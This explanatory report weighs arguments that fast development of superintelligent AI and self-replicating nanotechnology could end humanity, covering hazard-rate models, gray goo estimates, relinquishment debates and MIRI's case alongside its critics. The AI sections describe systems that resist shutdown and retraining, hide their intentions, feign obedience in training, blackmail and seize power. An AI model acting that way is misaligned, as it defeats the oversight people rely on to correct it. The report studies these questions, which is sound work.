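# Does the rapid development of machine intelligence and nanotechnology threaten human survival? The arguments for and against

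## The claim, its terms and its origins

Since the 1980s, some scientists and philosophers have argued that two technologies could cause human extinction. One is artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at every kind of thinking. The other is molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building products atom by atom with molecular machines, some of which could build copies of themselves. Many of these writers also argue that rapid development increases the danger because it leaves little time to develop protective measures. Some critics think the danger is imaginary. Others think it is real but has little to do with speed, or that delay would do more harm than good.

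The argument about nanotechnology gets much less attention now than it did around 2000, while the argument about the speed of development gets more. In 2026 Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued that slowing down could give safety researchers another year or two, and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed a cap on the risk of catastrophe that each leading company may create per month. The economist Li Gan modeled such proposals mathematically in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), and this report uses several definitions from that paper.

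Put in order, the steps of the argument are these:

1. People can build machines that far exceed the best humans at practically all intellectual tasks, or molecular machines that copy themselves, or both.
2. Such machines can build their own successors, so their abilities or their numbers may grow faster than people can respond.
3. Through bad design, malice or accident, such machines could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.
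4. The measures that would prevent this do not exist yet, and inventing them takes time.
5. The faster the machines arrive, the less of that time people have.
6. Therefore the rapid development of these machines makes the end of humanity likelier.

Premises 1 to 3 concern the machines, and premises 4 and 5 concern how fast they are developed. Someone can accept the first three without thinking that speed matters much. The argument can also succeed for one technology and fail for the other, since the case for dangerous AI does not depend on molecular machines being possible. The argument does not by itself show that people should slow down, which requires the further premise that somebody can do so without making things worse.

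### Terms

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A stable world tyranny that held humanity back for good would therefore count, even if billions of people lived under it. Bostrom excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan because humanity as a whole could recover from it. AI is an awkward case because the definition refers to intelligent life from Earth rather than to *Homo sapiens*, and a machine that killed every human would itself be an intelligence from Earth. Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence both among the causes of sudden extinction and among the causes of futures that realise only a sliver of what was possible and desirable.

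"Risk" in this definition is subjective. Before the first atomic test there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people had to decide with the knowledge they had. By the same reasoning, if superintelligence or replicators turn out to be impossible, they will still have been a risk for as long as nobody could rule them out. Bostrom also stresses that nobody can handle such risks by trial and error, since there may be no chance to learn from the first error.

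*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a superintelligence as far more effective than human brains in all intellectual work, including strategy, science and invention. A program that beats everyone at chess does not qualify. The AI Futures Project uses a similar threshold, AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Neither definition specifies whether such a machine would think like a very fast person or in some better way. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called the fast version "weak superhumanity" and doubted that speed alone would achieve much. He suggested that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never produce a human insight.

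Molecular nanotechnology, unlike the nanoscale coatings and powders now on sale, centers on a device called the assembler. Bostrom described it in 2002 as a machine that could build a wide range of three-dimensional structures to atomic precision. It would need a detailed design, feedstock chemicals and energy. An assembler that can build another assembler is a replicator. The replicators that worry people would be about the size of a bacterium and could feed on ordinary organic matter.

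Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. In Bostrom's example of failure, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns the whole solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked. Alignment does not protect anyone from developers with bad goals. Bostrom treated that as a separate danger, in which a small group chooses the goals of the first superintelligence and rules through it.

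### Three meanings of "rapid"

People who say that AI is developing too rapidly may mean any of three things. The first is that superintelligence will arrive early, for example in 2028 rather than 2060. The second is that takeoff, the period between AI that automates AI research and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, will be short. The third is that capabilities are growing faster than protective work, regardless of the dates involved.

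Estimates differ most on how long takeoff would last. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) contrasts a "hard" takeoff, fast enough to cause a break in history, with a "soft" one, in which relatively stable machines improve incrementally and never enter a runaway cycle. Vinge imagined that takeoff might end the human era in a month or two, or even a day or two. The AI Futures Project estimates 18 months if a lab runs at full speed, a figure Gan adopts.

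An argument about one of these meanings can fail for the others, or even point the opposite way. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of Bostrom's 2014 book as premises and conclusions, contains a good example. Society will prepare seriously for superintelligence only when a large research effort is visibly under way. An effort that starts earlier has less existing technology to build on, so it takes longer to finish. Hence an early start gives people more time to prepare. Anyone who thinks preparation time is what matters then has a reason to want the work to begin sooner. (The argument does assume that a visible research effort really does set off serious preparation.)

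Machine intelligence can also arrive early even if developers slow down at the final step, where the danger is greatest. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) concludes that under many assumptions it is best to move quickly to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area, and then pause before deploying it fully.

The balance between capabilities and protection can change without changing the date of any milestone. In Gan's account of the pacing proposals, a "safety floor" moves computing power from serving customers to safety research and leaves capability research alone, so AI arrives at the same time but with more protection in place. A pause in which all computing power goes to serving customers delays every milestone, but the lab learns nothing about safety in the meantime.

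A forecast that AI is coming soon is therefore not enough to support premise 5, which depends on whether people have enough time to do the protective work required. A short takeoff directly reduces that time, because some of the work may be possible only once the dangerous systems exist to study. An early arrival matters only if people would have used the extra years before a later one to do this work.

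### Hazard rates, state risk and step risk

Arguments about speed concern how danger builds up over time. The standard tool for measuring this is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. In Gan's example, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12. The chance of catastrophe within the year is then 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because each month's hazard applies only if no catastrophe happened in the months before.

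The same formula can also convert a total probability into a monthly hazard. The AI Futures Project's worked example puts the chance of catastrophe during a full-speed takeoff at 75 percent. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 1.39, which over 18 months averages nearly 0.08 a month. The group's suggested cap of 1 percent a month is strict by comparison, but a company that stayed exactly at the cap for the same 18 months would still run a risk of about 16 percent.

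EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference page on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, credits the distinction between these two kinds of risk mainly to Bostrom's 2014 book. A state risk depends on how long people remain in a dangerous condition. Asteroids are a state risk because, if nobody learns to deflect them, the chance of a major impact by 2030 is higher than the chance of one by 2029. A step risk arises from the transition to a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the transition takes.

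In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg (2017) graphed humanity's chance of surviving to a given date under state risks and step risks. A constant state risk makes the curve decay exponentially, while a step risk makes it drop once. If nothing else changes, the drop is the same size whether it comes early or late. It is therefore better to reduce state risks as soon as possible, because each year of delay lowers the chance of survival. It is also better to put off a risky transition, perhaps indefinitely, unless it would reduce the state risks. In that case sooner is better, provided that hurrying does not make the drop bigger. Much of the dispute over AI is about whether hurrying would make it bigger.

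In Gan's model, AI carries both kinds of risk. A system already in use can act against its developers' intentions at any time, so state hazard accumulates month by month. Training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows adds step hazard, which grows with the capability gained. Slowing development spreads the same gain over more months, which adds state hazard and does not, on its own, reduce step hazard.

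For illustration, suppose the state hazard is 0.01 a month and the whole climb to superintelligence carries a step hazard of 0.2. An 18-month takeoff then has a cumulative hazard of 0.38, which is a 32 percent chance of catastrophe. Stretching it to 36 months raises the total to 0.56 and the chance to 43 percent. But if people use the added time for safety research, and that research halves both hazards throughout, the chance over 36 months falls to 24 percent, lower than for the 18-month takeoff. So premises 4 and 5 do not quite establish the conclusion by themselves. For less time to mean more risk, people must also be able to use added time to reduce the danger by more than the time itself increases it. Gan calls the rate at which safety research does this the central unknown, and nobody has measured it.

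Bostrom expected in 2002 that destructive nanotechnological replicators would be easier to build than a defence against them, which implies a period of vulnerability before the defence is ready. That period is a state risk, so the shorter it is, the better. He therefore favoured getting superintelligence early to reduce the risk from nanotechnology, since superintelligence would speed up the whole field and bring the defences sooner.

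### Where the argument came from

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) recounts that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. Turing did not explain in detail why the change would be quick. Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, gave an explanation in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

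That is premise 2 for AI, and nearly every later author has taken it from Good. The reasoning has a gap, since each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good, writing during the Cold War, wanted the machine built quickly as a way out of humanity's other troubles, and did not intend the argument as a warning. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that quotations usually omit the opening sentence of Good's paper: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." They often also omit the condition that the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". In a biographical note of 1998, 33 years after the paper, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make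 it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the year 2000, which proved wrong. Vinge, speaking at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993, expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and would have been surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030. He also described consequences that Good had not explored. He argued that a runaway of this kind might take only days, that human extinction was one possible result, and that no government could prevent the runaway, because any country that banned the work would ensure that someone else got there first. Vinge allowed that it might never happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain.

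Nanotechnology entered the discussion through the engineer Eric Drexler and later the computer scientist Bill Joy. In 2002 Bostrom listed ways intelligent life might suddenly end, in rough order of probability. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, ahead of nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence came fourth, and a nanotechnology accident sixth. Bostrom offered the order only as a basis for discussion, and few people who worry about both technologies today would keep it.

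Writers discuss machine intelligence and nanotechnology together because each might build its own successors. A nuclear bomb destroys only what is in range, and people have to build the next one. A replicator, a machine the size of a bacterium that copies itself, could multiply without human help. If each machine made one copy of itself per round, a single machine would become about a thousand after ten rounds and about a million after twenty. AI that does AI research would likewise take over the work of producing better AI. In both cases people would lose the control that comes from having to do each step themselves.

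The likeness is imperfect because replicators multiply without becoming more intelligent and eventually run out of feedstock and energy. An intelligence explosion increases ability, which might make it possible to get around those constraints. Nanotechnology may also be harder for governments to monitor. Bostrom worried that it would need neither rare materials nor large factories, while the most capable AI depends on specialised chips in large data centres, which Gan describes as detectable.

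There are five main views of the argument. Those who fear self-replicating nanotechnology hold that someone will release, by malice or by mistake, machines that multiply faster than any defence can respond. Others hold that superhuman AI would destroy humanity however slowly it was developed. Those who see speed itself as the danger accept every premise and conclude that slower development would be safer. A fourth group thinks delay would cause more deaths than it prevents, and objects that the argument ignores everyone who will die waiting for a technology that could have cured them. The sceptics reject premise 1 or premise 2, and expect humans to keep control of both technologies.

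## The view that self-replicating nanotechnology could end human life

People who hold this view fear self-replicating machines that feed on living matter. They think someone could build such a machine, though some chemists deny this, and their argument is about what would happen if someone did.

### Gray goo

Eric Drexler gave the original version in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that popularized the word "nanotechnology". He first estimated how long a replicator would take to copy itself. Its mechanical arms, chemical processors, simple computer and reader for the instruction tape would contain fewer than 150 million atoms in total, but he assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. Placing a million atoms a second, the machine would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, which is about as long as a bacterium takes to divide in good conditions. *Kinematic Self-Replicating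 Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, reprints the calculation.

Each copy then starts making copies too. Ten hours contain 36 periods of 1,000 seconds, so one replicator becomes 2^36, or about 69 billion. Together they would weigh only about a milligram, since a replicator of a billion carbon atoms weighs some 2 × 10^−17 kg. But at the same rate their mass would pass a ton within a day and the mass of the Earth within two days. Drexler did not expect this to happen, because the replicators in his example float in a bottle of chemicals that would run out first.

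Fast doubling alone does not show that replicators would overrun the Earth. Bacteria double about as fast and have not done so, because each kind can digest only certain things and survive only in certain conditions. Drexler argued that replicators might escape such limits because designed machines might outperform organisms. In his examples, artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants with foliage that no animal could eat. Tough artificial bacteria that could digest anything might spread on the wind and turn the living world to dust within days.

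Drexler called this the "gray goo" problem. The machines need not be gray or gooey. He chose the name to show that something can win the competition for survival and still be worth less than a single species of weed. He thought that a laboratory accident might start the process, and that people might be unable to stop it, "at least if we make no preparation". He wanted people to prepare by building a shield of defensive nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. The speed of development matters because the shield would have to be ready before the replicators appeared.

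### Heat, energy and detection

Freitas (2000) first tried to quantify such a spread in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*. ("Ecophagy" means eating the environment.) He estimated that the simplest replicator able to digest all kinds of living matter would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If nothing stopped them, the descendants of one replicator could use up the carbon in the biosphere in about two hours. They would have to eat living matter because it supplies both carbon and energy, while ordinary rock contains little of either.

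Several obstacles would slow self-replicating machines down. Machines drifting on the wind at 10 metres a second would need about a month to cover the world from one starting point, though they might start from many. The designs that existed in 2000 also used a lot of sulphur, which is scarce in living things, and this shortage could make copying up to 41 times slower.

The limit set by waste heat is harder to get around. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicator gives off about 100 megajoules, about six times the energy in a kilogram of sugar. On his figures, the last doubling, in which the machines consume what remains of the biosphere, would release roughly 5 × 10^23 joules. An Earth four degrees warmer would radiate about 10^16 watts more into space. The last doubling would therefore have to take at least 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 19 months, to keep the warming within four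 degrees.

Freitas rounds this to 20 months and gives it as the time for the whole process, but it seems to cover only the last doubling. He estimates that the period in which heat limits the speed of replication lasts about twice as long as the final doubling, which would make it about three years.

He chose four degrees because he thought climate monitoring would detect that much warming immediately. No physical limit prevents the machines from causing more. If they heated the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water, the last doubling would take about 12 days. At higher temperatures, they would boil the living things they feed on. Even 12 days is slower than Drexler's "days", but not slow enough to be very reassuring by itself.

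The results also depend heavily on the figure of 100 megajoules. These are the times that Freitas calculated for the last doubling, converted from seconds:

| Heat given off per kilogram built | With 4 °C of warming | At the boiling point of water |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 19 months | 12 days |
| 10 megajoules | 2 months | 28 hours |
| 1 megajoule | 6 days | 3 hours |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

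Drexler had calculated that 0.1 megajoules per kilogram might be possible in theory, but Freitas thought early machines would need far more. Nobody had a design that reached Drexler's figure, and plants, even after a very long evolution, use about 38 megajoules to fix a kilogram of carbon.

Replicators could also spread slowly enough to escape heat sensors, but that would take many years. They would have to outpace plant regrowth, which means removing somewhere between 0.4 and 10 percent of the world's biomass every year. Meanwhile, people could find them by sampling soil, water and air.

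Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring would catch every kind of spread he had examined in time for an effective defence. But that defence relies on people having already built and deployed nanomachines about as sophisticated as the replicators. In one of his cases, the replicators float in the air and live on sunlight and carbon dioxide. They would block out the sun about three and a half hours after instruments could first detect any dimming, which is too little time to invent a countermeasure. Freitas gives good grounds for thinking that a prepared world could stop gray goo, but this does not weaken premise 4 of the argument, that the protective measures do not exist yet and take time to invent.

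He therefore recommended an immediate international moratorium on building artificial life in nonbiological hardware, with an exception for software simulations because preparation depends on them. He also recommended satellite monitoring of the Earth's surface for unexplained hot spots and a long research programme on defences.

Freitas thought gray goo was very unlikely to arise purely by accident, because a machine that can digest everything would take years of deliberate design. He worried more about attacks. Defenders have most of their advantages while hostile machines are still multiplying, so they would need to find the machines early, and he accepted that this would take very extensive surveillance.

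### Factories instead of replicators

By 2004 Drexler no longer thought gray goo was the main danger. That year he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" in the journal *Nanotechnology*. Foresight Institute's *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release from the organisation Drexler had co-founded, attributes the change to later work showing that manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines. His first paper on the subject, in 1981, had used living cells, which reproduce, as its model.

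In the newer design, tiny machines sit in fixed positions, as on an assembly line, and join small parts into larger ones until the product is big enough to use. The factory fits on a desk, and a machine removed from the factory does nothing. The system does not need to move about or run on natural materials, and it cannot evolve by small mutations. Output could still grow exponentially, since factories can presumably make more factories, but each new one would depend on people to supply it.

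This weakens the case that runaway replication could start by accident. In 1986 Drexler imagined a free-living replicator escaping from a laboratory, but nobody has a commercial reason to build such a replicator if factories do the same job more simply. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), he calls the scenario "an obsolete distraction", though he adds that no physical law forbids runaway replication. The lack of a commercial reason offers much less protection against malice, since someone who wants to cause destruction may not care about efficiency. Phoenix and Drexler replied that other weapons would be easier to build and more likely to attract funding, but they still wanted a ban on building anything that resembles a dangerous replicator.

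Drexler now saw the chief danger as what people would choose to do with the technology while countries and companies competed. Open Philanthropy (2014), a grant-making organisation, recorded Phoenix's account of how that could go wrong. General-purpose factories would shorten the cycle of designing, building and testing new weapons, and could then produce them in rapidly growing numbers. A country with a large enough lead might gain a decisive military advantage. Its rivals would foresee this, so they might race to catch up, or one side might attack before the other was ready.

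In an essay archived by the Foresight Institute, the physicist Mark Gubrud reached a similar conclusion. He expected both the actual and the perceived balance of power to shift abruptly, and thought countries would probably rearm and go to war before the technology stabilized again. He believed arms control with inspections could keep the peace, but only with more cooperation and restraint than countries had ever shown.

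This version of the argument depends heavily on how quickly countries can build new arsenals. If it takes decades, a country that falls behind has time to catch up or negotiate, but if it takes weeks, a small lag could be fatal and the temptation to strike first is strong. An arms race is a weaker candidate for human extinction than gray goo, which would kill everyone if nobody stopped it, whereas most wars leave survivors. A war could still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense if the winner ruled the world permanently and badly, but that needs a separate argument.

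### Joy and relinquishment

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought gray goo to a much larger audience four years before Drexler's change of emphasis. Bill Joy was chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had spent his career building software and microprocessors, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. Physicists had once persuaded him that nanotechnology might not work, but he changed his mind in 1999, when he heard that circuits made from single molecules had become practical. He came to think the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years, but it did not happen.

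Joy grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because he thought the products of all three could reproduce and "quickly get out of control". He also feared that these technologies would give individuals and small groups a power to destroy that only states had held. Building a nuclear weapon took rare materials and secret information, and other weapons of mass destruction also tended to need large programmes. The new technologies would need little besides knowledge, which people can copy freely. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He also thought destructive uses of nanotechnology would be far easier to develop than constructive ones.

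The worry about small groups still applies if nanotechnology relies on factories instead of replicators. A desktop machine that could make almost anything could make weapons for its owner, unless its manufacturer found a reliable way to restrict what it builds.

Joy had no faith in Drexler's shield because an immune system for the biosphere might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the living things it was supposed to protect. He thought shields against the other two technologies would have the same problem, and that no shield would be ready in time. He concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, meaning giving up the development of technologies that are too dangerous and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

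Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The reasoning was that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy, so a country that develops them makes itself less safe. The same would be true of replicators. Joy admitted that the precedent fits less well in another respect. Nuclear research had divided fairly cleanly into military and civilian work, and governments could detect tests. By contrast, companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and the same research would serve good and bad purposes. To enforce relinquishment, inspectors would need access to commercial laboratories and computer networks on an unprecedented scale. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy, but hoped that new protections for intellectual property and a code of ethics for scientists would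 make it tolerable.

### The replies

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, agreed with him about the danger but not the remedy. In *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), he says that he often ended up defending Joy against people who thought such machines impossible. But he argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as a single project, because it resulted from a trend towards smaller parts in every branch of engineering. He also argued that giving up whole fields would mean telling people with cancer that nobody would develop their treatments, and would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise.

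Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment. Researchers would agree not to build anything that can replicate in a natural environment, a rule the Foresight Institute had already proposed. They would also avoid machines that carry their own instructions for replication. In Merkle's "broadcast architecture", replicators must get their instructions from a secure central server, so they stop copying themselves when the server stops sending instructions.

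Kurzweil cited computer viruses, which also replicate, as evidence that defences can keep up. He estimated that they do far less than 0.1% as much damage as computers and networks do good. He knew that they rarely kill anyone, but argued that people would respond much more intensely to something that did. But computer security improved by trial and error, after many successful attacks, and Bostrom had ruled out that method for existential risks. Low average damage is also weak evidence about the safety of a technology that could, at worst, end human life.

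In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), the philosopher Max More calls relinquishment both unworkable and unethical. He puts the chance of successful worldwide relinquishment at practically zero, because six billion people would never all agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. He notes that governments have failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect. Partial relinquishment, he argues, would disarm responsible people and leave the power with those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition".

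More applied the same reasoning to Kurzweil's compromise. Careful developers might follow fine-grained rules, but reckless ones would not, so he wanted open societies to speed up and be the first to understand both the technology and the defences against it. That conclusion depends on defence gaining more than attack from faster progress, which Joy denied and Bostrom doubted in 2002. More's ethical objection to relinquishment was that it would leave billions of people suffering from diseases that the new technologies might cure. He also argued, though few readers who accept the danger are likely to agree, that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's chances of survival, because he valued the free search for knowledge and the drive to overcome human limits above survival alone.

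The two sides are closer on free-living replicators than the tone of their exchange suggests. Freitas wanted a moratorium on them, Kurzweil endorsed the Foresight Institute's rule against them, and Phoenix and Drexler later called for a prohibition. Even Max More accepted that people might voluntarily give up inherently dangerous methods where safer ones exist. The disagreement with Joy is about how much else must be given up. If a dangerous replicator is many difficult steps away from an ordinary factory, a narrow ban would require giving up little else, and inspectors would have something definite to look for. If it is only a few steps away, a narrow ban will fail, and the limits on knowledge that Joy demands become harder to avoid.

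Joy later moved towards the narrower position. In October 2005 he and Kurzweil wrote an article in *The New York Times* objecting to the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They asked for limits on publishing such information and for a very large research programme on defences against new viruses.

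## The view that superhuman AI would destroy humanity at any pace

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, and Soares is its president. They made the case to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's *The Problem* sets it out more briefly. The argument applies no matter who builds the machine or why. The pace of development also matters little, since MIRI thinks the work needed to protect humanity would take generations.

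### The argument step by step

The argument begins with MIRI's claim that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can often give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of human brains. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, started with no knowledge of human play and was better than every human player after three days. Go is a favourable example, though, because a program can play itself millions of times and the rules determine who won. Scientific research gives slower and less certain feedback.

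MIRI argues that a machine that can carry out long and difficult projects will also pursue goals, meaning only that it will keep acting on the world in ways that lead to a particular outcome, whether or not it has anything like desire. The chess program Stockfish, for example, searches for another way to win whatever its opponent does. A machine needs the same persistence to finish a project that takes months, because plans keep going wrong. AI companies are trying to build machines that can finish such projects.

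MIRI then argues that developers cannot reliably choose what the goal will be. Developers write a learning procedure that adjusts a neural network until its outputs score well, rather than writing the system line by line, and nobody can read the resulting goals off the network. The problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue is called outer alignment, and the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system is called inner alignment. MIRI regards inner alignment as the more basic difficulty, mainly because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but people came to like sweet and fatty food rather than to care about spreading their genes. That taste helped spread their genes until they invented junk food. Training might likewise produce goals that match the developers' intentions only while the system has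 few options.

Almost any goal would give such a machine reasons to gain resources and to prevent people from stopping it. It cannot pursue its goal if it is switched off, and if people retrain it to pursue a different goal, the old one will probably go unmet. It would therefore have reason to resist both, even without an instinct for survival. Energy and materials help with nearly every goal, and humans need many of the same resources. People could also build a rival superintelligence. MIRI compares humanity to crabgrass on a construction site, which builders destroy without hating it.

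MIRI argues that people would lose the resulting conflict. It suggests imagining, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary humans, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. It accepts that experiments take time and that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster. But it expects a superintelligence to need fewer tests, to favour very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow quick experiments, and to hide its intentions until it was sure to win.

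Finally, nobody would get a second attempt at making AI safe. Up to some point, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. Beyond that point it could do both, so whatever keeps it safe must already work. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap between "before" and "after" the central difficulty of alignment. Engineers can test their ideas only before that point, and such tests may reveal little about how an AI would act once it had real power, especially if it knows it is being watched.

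### Why a few more years would not be enough

MIRI thinks more time could help, but it expects survival to require a much longer delay than a slight slowdown is likely to provide. It says several generations of researchers might have to work on alignment first.

On this view, superintelligence is almost purely a step risk, and the step is nearly always fatal. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent if governments do not intervene aggressively and soon. A 90 percent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 2.3. If two extra years of research halved that hazard, the chance would fall to 68 percent, a great improvement but still an absurd risk to take. MIRI could therefore reject a short delay as a solution even if it accepted that the delay would help.

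MIRI also thinks that even a well-funded crash programme for this research would fail, because too few experts can tell a sound proposal from a fatal one, and people have strong incentives to oversell their favourite ideas. It does not expect AI to do the research for humans either. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, a 2024 MIRI paper, argues that an AI doing new science has to learn new facts and skills. Its abilities would therefore change as it worked, and its behaviour in training would become a poorer guide to its later behaviour.

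Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, believes by contrast that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 can act, cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. MIRI's argument implies that today's models are still too weak to teach researchers much. The value of a short delay depends largely on who is right.

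MIRI proposes a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, lasting at least until scientists agree that people can build it without destroying themselves. It thinks a ban by the United States and a few allies would not be enough. As a first step, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch", the ability to shut down advanced AI projects quickly. They would have to find out who is doing the work, track the hardware, confine the most advanced projects to a few monitored sites and agree in advance who can order a shutdown. MIRI hopes that people who reject a ban will still support the off switch, since it would also help with smaller accidents. MIRI sees no sense in countries racing to build a superintelligence, because whoever built one would not control it.

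### Would AI trained on human text share human values?

Critics have attacked the comparison with evolution more than any other part of the argument. Quintin Pope, in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, expects AI minds to resemble human minds because they learn mostly from text that humans wrote. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, adds that natural selection could not have made early humans care about spreading their genes, because they had no concept of a gene. A language model has concepts of honesty and helpfulness early in its training, so later training can build on them.

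In *If AIs are trained on human data*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training an AI on human text makes it more likely to have human-like concerns, but they do not think this helps much. They compare it to hoping that monkeys typing at random will produce Shakespeare. Someone who will settle for the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typing errors corrected, has a far better chance than someone who wants all of Shakespeare, but will still be disappointed. The analogy assumes that training hits its target almost by chance, which Pope and Carlsmith deny.

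Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, make the most detailed attack on the analogy between natural selection and AI training. (They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and say their critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.) Natural selection acts only on the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life. AI training adjusts every connection in the network directly, as learning does in a brain. Learning can also shape values. For example, a child raised where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. Barnett and colleagues conclude that developers mostly get what they train for.

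The reply is that a child learns with a human brain. *Human Values Are Contingent*, also on the book's website, compares AI to a robot arm, which does the work of a human arm without any blood. An AI might learn to do everything a kind person does by quite different means, and then act differently from a kind person in new circumstances. That is possible, but the comparison does not show that it is likely.

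Barnett and colleagues also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer hardly any evidence that AI has alien motives. The book's online appendix lists cases such as a model that resorted to blackmail and another that praised Hitler. People do these things too, so the cases fit human-like drives at least as well as alien ones. Carlsmith argues that people who treat bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should treat good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that a system which acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not therefore 95 percent nice. This is a fair warning, but it would be more persuasive if they said what good behaviour would change their minds. Still, human-like drives are not very reassuring in a machine that nobody can stop, since people with unchecked power have often done terrible things.

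Carlsmith's main objection is that AI does not need the right values to be safe. He accepts that the motives of current systems may be quite strange, and that a machine pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals with great force would produce a worthless world. But developers could more modestly aim for a system that follows instructions and refuses to do certain things, such as deceiving its developers or resisting shutdown. Its motives could be strange and flawed as long as it refused in the situations it actually faced. Image-recognition systems make errors no human would, and people still find them reliable enough to use. Developers could then use the instruction-following systems to work on making the next generation safe.

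This would make alignment considerably easier if it worked, but Carlsmith acknowledges that it could fail. A system might find a harmful plan that none of its refusals covers, or pretend to be obedient during training. Its refusals must also hold the first time it has a real chance to seize power, which is the same "first try" problem that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Carlsmith calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives in machines smarter than people, and wants to move beyond this quickly.

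### Can developers correct errors as they go?

Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp line between "before" and "after". Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool, but it could not take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through a similar middle range, in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. Developers will see problems and fix them, as makers of cars and planes did. OpenAI's models became much easier to control in this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without any grand solution to alignment.

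Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about people who try to enslave dragons. How fast the dragons grow up hardly matters, because once mature, they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about dragons. The story's point is that a system that cannot yet defeat humans has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals are. Developers who keep correcting what they can see might therefore end up with a system that only looks safe. MIRI thinks current methods mostly change surface behaviour, and compares them to training a tiger with a whip, which teaches it not to eat its trainer without making it share the trainer's wish to live.

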